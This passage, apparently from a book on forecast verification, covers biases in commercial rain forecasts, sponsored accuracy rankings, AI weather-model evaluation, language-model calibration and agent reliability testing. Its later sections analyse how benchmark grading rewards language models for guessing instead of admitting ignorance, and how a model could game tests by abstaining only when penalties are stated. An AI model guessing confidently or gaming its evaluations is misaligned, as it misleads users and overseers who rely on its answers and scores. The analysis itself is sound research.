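The 2011 study was much larger. It covered 12.8 million forecasts for 734 stations from November 2008 to October 2010, and it compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service and with CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to other businesses. By then the wet bias had shrunk. This table gives the average stated chance of rain minus the observed frequency, in percentage points, with the seasons combined:

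| Days ahead | Weather Channel, 2004–06 | Weather Channel, 2008–10 | National Weather Service, 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.4 | +1.8 | −2.4 |
| 2 | +3.1 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| 3 | +3.1 | −2.3 | −5.5 |

The second study left out same-day forecasts, where the bias had been largest, so it can't show whether that bias persisted. The study does show that Silver's figure, that it rained after 5% of "20%" forecasts, is a poor guide to The Weather Channel's later forecasts. In the southeastern states, which Bickel and colleagues reported separately, it rained after about 17% of the channel's 20% forecasts.

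The National Weather Service underestimated the chance of rain by more than The Weather Channel overestimated it. Part of this dry bias is probably an artefact, because the Weather Service's website usually showed no number when the chance of rain was below 20%, and the researchers counted a blank as 0%. CustomWeather's forecasts were also too dry at every range, so commercial forecasts are not always too wet. However, CustomWeather sells to businesses, so it may get fewer complaints about unexpected rain.

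The National Weather Service still had more skill:

| Days ahead | Weather Service, Oct–March | Weather Channel, Oct–March | Weather Service, April–Sept | Weather Channel, April–Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 35.8% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 40.9% | 36.9% | 29.5% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 26.9% | 22.3% | 19.9% |

A forecaster can be both more biased and more skilful than a rival because a modest bias lowers skill only slightly. An error of 5.5 percentage points in every forecast adds only 0.003 to the Brier score (0.055 squared), which lowers skill by less than two points in this comparison. Resolution had a far larger effect, as Bickel and colleagues confirmed by splitting the scores with Murphy's decomposition.

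The comparison slightly disadvantaged The Weather Channel. Its forecasts covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time everywhere, while the Weather Service's 12-hour period began earlier in the day further west, so on the Pacific coast the company's "one day ahead" was three hours further ahead. But in the Northeast, where the periods matched, the Weather Service's skill was still 11% to 25% higher in the cool season and 1% to 23% higher in the warm season. The researchers also kept one provider's forecast when another's was missing, so the providers were not all scored on exactly the same cases. They found that this affected about 3% of the data and didn't change the conclusions.

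Bickel and colleagues concluded that The Weather Channel added convenience to the government's forecasts but not skill. The added convenience was that a daytime forecast is more useful in California than one that starts at 4 a.m. When told that CustomWeather's forecasts beyond a week clustered at odd values, the company's chief executive agreed that the method needed improvement.

### ForecastWatch and its clients

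Eric Floehr, the second author of the 2011 study, owns ForecastWatch, which has monitored weather forecasts commercially since 2003. Rival companies cite its rankings in their advertising. AccuWeather (2020) called it an "independent forecast tracker", and The Weather Company's *All forecasts are not created equal* (2025) calls it "the independent measure of accuracy". (The Weather Company owns The Weather Channel's website and forecasts.)

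AccuWeather and The Weather Company have also both paid for ForecastWatch's reports. AccuWeather commissioned one on temperature and wind forecasts worldwide (ForecastWatch, 2022). IBM, which then owned The Weather Company, commissioned another and announced its results (IBM, 2021). IBM also commissioned a later report, which Meteorological Technology International covered. The Weather Company sponsored the most recent one, according to the notes to its brochure.

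| Years covered | Sponsor | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | AccuWeather | AccuWeather |
| 2017–2020 | IBM | The Weather Company |
| 2017–2022 | IBM | The Weather Company |
| 2021–2024 | The Weather Company | The Weather Company |

The sponsor came first in all four sponsored reports, and two different companies were ranked most accurate in overlapping years. This can happen without anyone falsifying results, because the reports compared providers in different ways. The report for AccuWeather compared five providers on temperature and wind up to five days ahead. The report on 2017–2022 compared 23 providers on 84 measures and counted how often each finished first.

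Counting first places can make a tiny lead look enormous. In the AccuWeather report, the company's average error for maximum temperature was 2.75 °F, against 2.78 °F for The Weather Channel. No user could notice a difference of 0.03 °F, but a provider with that lead on all 84 measures would finish first 84 times and its rival never. The Weather Company's claim to be "nearly 4x more likely to be the most accurate" than its closest competitor is about the number of wins and reveals nothing about their size. (AccuWeather's lead in wind speed was more substantial, with an average error of 3.39 km/h against 4.15 for the runner-up.)

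Rankings also depend on which providers are eligible. For its overall ranking, ForecastWatch's *Global and Regional Weather Forecast Accuracy Overview 2021-2024* considered only providers that forecast 14 days ahead in every category and in all four years. A company that forecast only five days ahead could not have won, however accurate its forecasts were.

The treatment of rain probabilities is a more serious flaw. ForecastWatch's *Analysis of One- to Five-Day-Out Global Temperature, Probability of Precipitation and Wind* (2018) measured the gap between the stated chance of precipitation and its observed frequency at each value from 0% to 100%, then averaged the gaps with equal weight. AccuWeather had the smallest average gap, 7.74 points, and ForecastWatch named it the most accurate. But this method measures only calibration, so a provider that gave the base rate every day would have won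 easily. The Brier score would have avoided this problem.

In the same report, it rained on 38% of the days for which The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance. This looks like the reverse of the wet bias, but the forecasts and the rain counts may have covered different hours. ForecastWatch counted rain over the full 24 hours, while The Weather Channel's forecasts in the earlier studies covered only the daytime. In the 2011 study, rain fell in about 22% of the 12-hour periods and 31% of the 24-hour ones. If The Weather Channel was still forecasting only for the daytime, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would have looked too low.

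There are also reasons to trust ForecastWatch's measurements. It collects all the forecasts for a place at the same moment and checks them against official weather stations. It explains its methods and sometimes reports results that its clients would not have wanted. ForecastWatch's *Analysis of 2024 One- to Five-Day-Out Forecasts* (2025) ranked Microsoft first with 79.51%, The Weather Channel second with 79.23%, and Foreca, a disclosed client, third.

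The most likely problem with sponsored reports is selection. A company has more reason to commission a report if it expects to win, and no reason to advertise one in which it loses. The individual error figures are therefore probably sound, but "most accurate" in a sponsored report is weak evidence that a reader should switch weather apps. The sponsorship can also be easy to miss. ForecastWatch did not name a sponsor in its announcement of the 2021–2024 report, and The Weather Company mentioned its role only in the source notes of its brochure.

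Looking for a single best forecaster may be misguided. For *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) collected about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City from the National Weather Service and the main local media. They found no clear answer as to who was best, and they posted the raw data so that others could check.

### Incentives, observations and control of the rules

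The public centres exchange scores partly to find faults in their models, so even a centre that ranks eighth learns something from the comparison. WMO's *Forecast Verifications* gives the aims as helping users make the best use of the forecasts and helping centres identify improvements. A company that sells forecasts or AI models, however, gains most from the comparisons it wins.

Public centres probably care about their rank too, and they could make their scores look better because they calculate them themselves. For example, they may leave out stations that fail a quality check. The lead centre can sometimes check the results independently. By 2012, ECMWF was itself scoring the rain forecasts of other centres that had sent it their data. ForecastWatch's rankings are less open to this kind of bias because the companies it ranks take no part in the calculations.

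Both arrangements depend on observations that no competitor controls. To check The Weather Channel's forecasts, Bickel and Kim needed only a public website, a spreadsheet and the government's archive of hourly rainfall. The Weather Channel couldn't have stopped them by declining to take part, and it could hardly have disputed whether it had rained.

The biggest difference between the WMO comparisons and ForecastWatch's sponsored reports is who can change the rules. A change to the WMO procedures generally needs a proposal from an expert team, a recommendation from a technical commission and a decision by WMO's executive council or congress. This process is slow, and the experts who draft the changes include staff of the centres being scored, but it prevents a centre from dropping a measure because it did badly on it last month. ForecastWatch's sponsored reports differ in the years, measures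 and competitors they cover, and readers can't tell which of those choices were made before the results were known.

ForecastWatch already runs a comparison closer to the WMO model on its free website, ForecastAdvisor. The site scores the major providers city by city with the same measures and updates the figures daily, so no company can withhold its results for a bad month. It also includes a baseline, which the report for AccuWeather lacks. The baseline is persistence, the assumption that the weather won't change. In the table for one town, the provider World Weather Online has an overall accuracy of 61.01%, compared with 60.87% for persistence.

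## AI weather models judged by the weather services' rules

In 2025 the National Hurricane Center used AI models in its daily forecasting for the first time. It scored them by the rules it already applied to its other models and published the results in March 2026. Other weather services are running similar comparisons and have found that some of their long-established scores make AI models look better than they are.

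### How an AI model learns to forecast

A physics-based weather model starts from an analysis of the current atmosphere and applies the equations of motion in steps of a few minutes. An AI model starts from the same kind of analysis but applies rules it has learned from past weather. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, calls the first approach mainly deductive and the second mainly inductive.

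In training, the model takes the state of the atmosphere at a past moment and predicts the state a few hours later, typically six. Software compares the prediction with the archive and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error slightly. This is repeated over decades of weather. To forecast ten days ahead, the trained model makes 40 six-hour forecasts in a row, each starting from the one before.

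*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the AI models national weather centres are developing learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, so these AI models still depend on physics-based ones. The AI models' forecasts can be as good as those of the leading physics-based models, with a small fraction of the computing power.

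### Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

The National Hurricane Center compared its official track forecasts with the mean of an ensemble from Google DeepMind. These are the average errors in 2025, in nautical miles, on identical cases:

| | Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 |
| | 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 |
| | 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
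| | 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific | 24 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| | 48 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| | 72 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| | 120 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. Its error was 16% smaller than theirs at 48 hours and 18% smaller at 72, so "slightly" is modest. In the eastern Pacific, its error at 120 hours was 22% smaller. The official forecasts did better by 4.6 nautical miles in the Atlantic at 120 hours, but over 59 forecasts that is weak evidence of a real difference. At that range the GFS, the US government's main global model, had a mean error of 362 nautical miles.

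DeepMind had no such lead in forecasting wind speed. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts had smaller errors than DeepMind's at all eight lead times. In the Atlantic, DeepMind did better from 36 to 60 hours ahead, and the official forecasts did better at 12, 24, 96 and 120 hours.

A model had to be available at least two-thirds of the time at every lead time to enter the comparison. DeepMind's model met this condition, although it missed the first five storms in the eastern Pacific and the first two in the Atlantic. The comparison leaves out those seven storms.

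The omission matters most in the eastern Pacific. The official error at 120 hours was 100.2 nautical miles over all 67 cases but 111.9 over the 49 in the comparison, so it must have averaged about 68 on the other 18. Those 18 were harder to forecast, judging by the error of CLIPER5, the centre's baseline, which works out at about 461 nautical miles on them and 404 on the rest. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the centre's best forecasts, and the published figures don't show how DeepMind would have done on those cases.

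The centre also makes sure that slow models don't benefit from extra time. If a model finishes its run after the forecasters' deadline, the centre takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position. However, forecasters could consult DeepMind's model when it arrived in time, so the official forecasts are not independent of it and may owe some of their accuracy to it.

The model seems to have done well again in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, a hurricane newsletter, calls its performance that season "blockbuster" and its forecast for Hurricane Isaias in October a "huge win". The centre will publish its own figures in the spring if it keeps to its usual schedule.

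### When the score is also the training target

More than 200 experts met in October 2025 to discuss how to evaluate AI forecasts. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports that one of their main concerns was the use of verification scores in training. Meteorologists traditionally calculate these scores after a forecast is finished, but many AI developers also use them to train their models, so the choice of score shapes the forecasts themselves. Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth, and others to forecasts of too much rain.

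AI weather models are most often trained to minimize squared error, and an example shows the problem with this. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass on either side of a port, bringing winds of 60 knots if it passes on one side and 20 knots if it passes on the other.

| Forecast | Squared error if 20 knots | Squared error if 60 knots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 knots | 0 | 1,600 | 800 |
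| 40 knots | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 60 knots | 1,600 | 0 | 800 |

The best forecast by this score is 40 knots, which is certain to be wrong. In general, if the possible outcomes have mean *m*, the expected squared error of a forecast *x* is

(*x* − *m*)² + variance of the outcomes

As with the Brier score, the forecaster can't change the last term, so the best choice is always the mean, *x* = *m*. For outcomes coded 0 or 1, the mean is the probability of the event, but for wind speeds it may be a speed that cannot occur.

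The average also hides rare dangers. If the chance of 60 knots were only 10%, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error would be 24 knots, and a harbour master who saw only that number would have no reason to move any boats.

A single run of a physics-based model is more like a random draw from the possible outcomes. In the example with equal odds, it would show 20 knots half the time and 60 knots the other half. Each forecast would be physically possible, but the expected squared error would be 800, twice that of always forecasting 40 knots, a speed that can't occur in this example.

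On a map, averaging blurs small features whose position is uncertain. A model that forecasts a sharp storm slightly out of place is penalized twice, once where it put the storm and once where the storm was. Hazen complained of the same problem with Finley's tornado districts in 1887. An AI model can learn to avoid the double penalty by blurring the storm.

### WP-MIP and the missing detail

McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found this blurring in the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), which a WMO working group started in late 2024. Eleven institutions have contributed forecasts, including ECMWF and the weather services of Canada, China, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The forecasts come from physics-based models, AI models, and hybrids in which an AI forecast steers the large-scale weather in a physics-based model. No private company had taken part at the time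 of writing, though the organisers would welcome submissions.

Each model makes 122 ten-day forecasts for the whole world, starting every third day of 2024. The organisers chose that year because many AI models had trained on data up to 2022, with some further tuning on later data. In one set of forecasts each centre starts from its own analysis, and in the other they all start from ECMWF's. Comparing the two sets helps separate the quality of a model from the quality of its starting data.

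In the routine WMO exchange, each centre can score its forecasts against its own analysis. WP-MIP addresses this weakness by scoring every model against analyses from five centres. Its data are open, and contributors can add forecasts to the archive but can't alter those already in it.

The first results cover temperature about 5 km up. The AI models of Canada, Japan and the United States, all derived from Google DeepMind's GraphCast, had errors similar to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and ECMWF's AI model had lower errors. From the eighth day on, China's AI model had the lowest error.

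McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues then measured how much wind energy the forecasts contained at different scales. After ten days, all the AI models had too little energy in features smaller than about 2,000 km. In China's model the deficit began at about 8,000 km, so it achieved its low error by weakening even very large weather patterns. Its developers had tuned it on forecasts up to ten days long, which probably trained it to leave out whatever it couldn't predict. Germany's AI model, trained only on three-hour forecasts, kept the most detail of the AI models, but its errors grew faster.

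The hybrids partly solve the problem. The Canadian and British hybrids had errors close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model and kept far more detail than the AI models that steered them, but their errors were 0.1 to 0.2 °C larger than those of the AI models alone. A weather service that ranked the models by squared error would therefore put the hybrids below AI models whose forecasts were much less realistic.

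### Extreme Weather Bench

Global averages are also a poor measure of how well models forecast dangerous weather. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from 2020 to 2024 of five kinds of event: heat waves, major freezes, outbreaks of severe storms, tropical cyclones, and atmospheric rivers (long bands of very moist air that can cause floods). The team includes researchers from universities, public weather agencies and two companies, Brightband and The Weather Company. Where possible, they check forecasts against weather stations and storm reports rather than ERA5.

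A model that always predicted disaster would score well on a test made up only of disasters. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. The benchmark also includes ordinary or marginal days for heat, cold and severe storms, so that models that overpredict these events score worse.

The researchers tested several AI models, including GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's AIFS, against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The results were mixed:

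| | AI models compared with HRES |
|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest heat wave, 2021 | Only AIFS predicted the highest temperature better at all lead times; none did for the overnight low |
| Marginal temperature days | All the AI models did better |
| Severe storm outbreaks | Better at locating the danger area, but too many warnings on marginal days |
| Atmospheric rivers | Better match to the affected area in almost all cases |
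| Tropical cyclones at landfall | Mostly better on pressure in the Western Hemisphere; worse on wind speed in the Eastern |

High overnight temperatures matter because people who can't cool down at night are more likely to die. A model could forecast these temperatures poorly and still have a good global average score, and a single score for all hazards would not show the problem.

When a test uses past weather, an AI model may already have trained on that weather. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that some recent models have trained on the complete ERA5 archive, which includes the weather in their test, and the organisers of WP-MIP expect the same to happen with the 2024 weather in theirs. Live forecasts, such as DeepMind's hurricane forecasts of 2025, avoid this problem because the weather hasn't happened yet.

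### The dispute over record-breaking weather

The sharpest disagreement is about weather more extreme than anything in the training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES. It tests how well the models predicted heat, cold and wind that broke the local records in ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their severity, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

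These AI models issue one value for each place and time, and the port example suggests why they did badly. On days when the wind reaches 60 knots, the forecast of 40 knots is 20 knots too low. A worse forecaster who always said 60 would look perfect on those days. Even an ideal forecast of the average will underestimate events that researchers select because they turned out to be extreme, and the underestimate can grow as the selection gets stricter. Zhang's results therefore don't prove that AI models can't extrapolate.

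Zhang himself is a co-author of a paper that tests how much the scoring matters. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on 708 starting times in 2022. They scored the same forecasts in several ways:

- **Squared error only where a record occurred:** HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind.
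- **A squared error weighted towards extremes, over all cases:** HRES did much worse than the AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best.
- **A probability score after statistical recalibration:** Neither side won consistently.

The first method ignores false alarms, and the second penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, so neither is neutral between the two kinds of error. The third removes systematic errors and then measures how much information the forecasts contain, but a user of the raw forecast would still face those errors. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier study, used the third method and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings.

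Biegert and colleagues also published the rates of misses and false alarms, from which one can calculate Gilbert's simpler ratio of 1884 (hits divided by all the cases in which a record was either forecast or observed):

| | HRES | GraphCast | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records missed | 47% | 70% | 73% |
| Heat forecasts that were false alarms | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Gilbert's simpler ratio, heat | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
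| Wind records missed | 62% | 91% | 90% |
| Wind forecasts that were false alarms | 62% | 68% | 36% |
| Gilbert's simpler ratio, wind | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The three models are close on heat by this measure, and the choice between HRES and Aurora depends mostly on whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm. HRES is well ahead on wind, so an emergency planner who had to use one of these raw forecasts to warn of record winds would have good reason to choose it.

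### Testing AI models that give probabilities

Newer AI models produce ensembles, so researchers can score their probabilities directly. Two papers from October 2026 did this for 2022 and compared the results with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tests Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of Google's GenCast model, on forecasts of heat over land up to five days ahead. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Statistical correction improved the ECMWF ensemble's score by 14%, not enough to match either AI model. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for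 WeatherNext 2.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on heat, cold and wind up to ten days ahead. It used the continuous ranked probability score, restricted to values beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat ECMWF's by 18–34% on heat and 34–41% on cold, but by ten days the leads had shrunk to 2–10% on heat and 9–17% on cold. On wind two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better than ECMWF's, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

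About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over ECMWF's ensemble on heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record was set. WeatherNext 2 gave those cases lower probabilities of a record than the ensemble did. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but WeatherNext 2 scored 3% worse than the ensemble on the records that did occur. The AI models' lead on heat grew for records broken by a wide margin, but the most extreme group contained only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heat wave.

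The rankings also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the starting state of HRES, which is close to ECMWF's operational analysis. It showed 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022, while ERA5 showed 622,799, and only 317,268 cases were in both. When the researchers switched to ERA5, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lost much of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some times of day. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, three of the AI models had learned from ERA5 and did well when judged by it, but they generally fell behind ECMWF on heat records when judged by the HRES data.

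Checking forecasts against weather stations reduces this problem, though both datasets also use station readings. Against 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the ECMWF ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. This is the best evidence in the dispute, because neither AI model trained directly on the station data. It suggests Engelke's statement is too broad, at least for heat. The evidence for AI is weaker for wind, and neither paper tested rain. Both papers cover a single year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic AI models too, according to Physics World.

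### Faults that scores don't reveal

Some AI forecasts are physically impossible, such as the negative rainfall that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues mention one model predicting. Such an error may barely affect a global average, but it gives forecasters a good reason to distrust the model. Ben-Bouallègue proposes that centres check forecasts against the laws of physics as well as observations, which he calls *falsification*. He also warns of "hallucinations", features that look statistically plausible but an expert would recognise as mistakes. These usually don't show up in scores, so people have to examine individual forecasts. WP-MIP plans to have working meteorologists judge rain forecasts without knowing which model produced them.

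ECMWF also keeps a public list of known faults in its AI model's forecasts. A forecaster who knows that a model tends to go wrong in a particular situation can allow for it when that situation arises, which is hard to do with an average error for the whole globe. The list can't replace a score, though, because it doesn't measure how good the forecasts are overall.

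## Language models: calibration tests and repeated runs

Researchers can score a language model as they would a weather forecaster if the model attaches a probability to each answer. OpenAI did this in 2023, when it published reliability diagrams for GPT-4. Developers seem to have published little similar work since. Outside researchers now test whether AI systems give the same result twice, and forecasting contests compare AI systems with people at predicting future events.

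### The GPT-4 calibration plot

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two reliability diagrams, one for the model before training with human feedback and one for the model after it. Both cover part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options per question. The model computes a probability for each option. OpenAI sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct.

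Each diagram comes with an *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. In the made-up set of 100 rain forecasts used earlier to explain Murphy's decomposition, the gap was 10 percentage points on 70 days, zero on 10 days and 20 points on the other 20. The expected calibration error is therefore

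0.7 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.11

Training on human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities match the outcomes less closely. Its calibration error rose about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074. The model doesn't seem to have lost knowledge, since the versions before and after this training did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the professional and academic exams that OpenAI tried.

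As with ForecastWatch's 2018 ranking of rain forecasts, a low calibration error alone proves little. A model that gave each of the four options 25% would have an error of zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also note this weakness of the measure in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. GPT-4 was clearly not such a model, since the version without human feedback answered 86.4% of the MMLU questions correctly.

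GPT-4's diagrams also describe the model's internal probabilities, which users never see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list two other signs of confidence: what the model says in words ("I am 80% sure") and how it behaves, for example by hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated by one of these three signs and badly calibrated by another. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule can judge its confidence only by its words and behaviour, which the diagrams don't cover.

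### Why later training can spoil calibration

In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. If it gave the correct piece a probability *f*, its penalty is −log *f*. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. For an event with true probability *p*, the expected penalty is

−*p* log *f* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

If a model gives probability *f* to an event whose true probability is *p*, the slope of its expected logarithmic penalty with respect to *f* is −*p*/*f* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero only when *f* = *p*. A model that gives 90% where it should give 70% can lower its penalty by coming down to 70%, so training pushes it there. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that if rescaling a model's probabilities would reduce the penalty, training hasn't reached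 even a local optimum.

In training on human feedback, people compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This procedure does not directly reward a model for being right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure.

Experiments on small models support this explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version also trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers. Preference training was the only one of these three steps that did not use a proper scoring rule.

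The damage to calibration may be reversible. The experiments in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from a small Qwen3 model whose final training had been reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. Further training on example answers lowered its average calibration error to 0.034. More reinforcement learning made the model more accurate, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting the confidence. A model that is always 95% sure will look better calibrated when its accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, even if it is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

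The chat format may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite their earlier finding that chat-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it came from a user.

### What developers publish now

In a 2026 paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports for all nine included results for dozens of capability and safety tests, but none included calibration. They meant the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The review doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

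To measure calibration, a tester needs a confidence level and a verdict of right or wrong for each question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that most current benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already provide both, so lack of data is a poor reason for omitting calibration results. Calibration is harder to measure for free-form writing, where many different answers may be acceptable and an answer can be partly right.

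Developers publish rates of wrong answers. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's tests put the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra at 4.2%, down from 12.2%. (A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.) This rate isn't the chance that a given answer is wrong, and how good it is depends on the questions. An error rate of 4.2% would be excellent on obscure questions about medieval law but poor on the capitals of Europe. The rate also doesn't show whether the model sounded less sure when it was wrong.

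Anthropic appears to treat calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "not guessing when confidence is low" among the properties the card includes under honesty. The summary describes tests that can show whether a model invents fewer facts or accepts fewer false premises than its predecessor, but these tests don't measure how often answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

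### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain hallucinations in two steps, beginning with pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but pretraining alone doesn't teach it to do so reliably.

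Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this hasn't been enough because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want a high place on the leaderboards therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

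Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model about the deduction in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right should expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, with 75% it is 3, and with 90% it is 9. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which must be a slip.)

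Suppose a well-calibrated model takes a 100-question test and assigns 95% confidence to 60 of its answers and 30% to the other 40. If it answers every question, it should get 57 + 12 = 69 right and 31 wrong. If it answers only the 60 high-confidence questions, it should get 57 right and 3 wrong and leave 40 blank.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it leaves 40 blank |
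|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 69 | 57 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 58.7 | 56 |
| 50% | 1 | 38 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | −24 | 48 |

Under ordinary grading, the policy that produces ten times as many false answers scores 12 points higher. It still scores slightly higher at a threshold of 25%, as it should, because a 30% chance of being right is above that threshold.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the answer does, just as the value of Finley's tornado warnings depended on how much harm a false alarm did. Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty suits every user. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is fair if the question states it, and that testers can then check a model at several thresholds. A model that passes at all of them is well calibrated in its behaviour, even if it never states a probability.

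One objection is that people don't state a penalty for wrong answers when they question a chatbot. A model might learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't, which would improve its test scores but not its answers to users. The scheme also treats all errors alike, so a birthday that is one day out carries the same penalty as an invented court case. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and also that a biography with one false sentence doesn't fit neatly into "right", "wrong" or "don't know".

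It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. The mathematics proves that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but not that developers' training closely follows public grading. A company could penalise guessing in its own training, whatever the leaderboards reward. The argument is most convincing as an explanation of why that company would look worse than its rivals on the leaderboards.

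At least one public ranking, the AA-Omniscience Index, now balances a model's recall of facts against its tendency to invent them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, the model came first on the index and on recall, but 15th on a component that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance.

Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 32 wrong and leaves 8 blank, while another gets 40 right, gets 20 wrong and leaves 40 blank. The first model scores higher, 28 to 20, if wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. But when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one instead of leaving a blank 80% of the time, compared with 33% for the second model. A user who can't check the answers may well prefer the second model.

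### Running the same task five times

A given day's weather happens only once, but testers can give an AI system the same task repeatedly. Repeated testing matters most for *agents*, language models that act through tools, for example by browsing the web or changing a customer's booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

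The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and combining it with the contents of a file. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and cancel bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent after every task how confident it was.

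Their measure of *outcome consistency* starts from *p*, the share of runs in which an agent solves a given task. The variance of a yes/no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which has a maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

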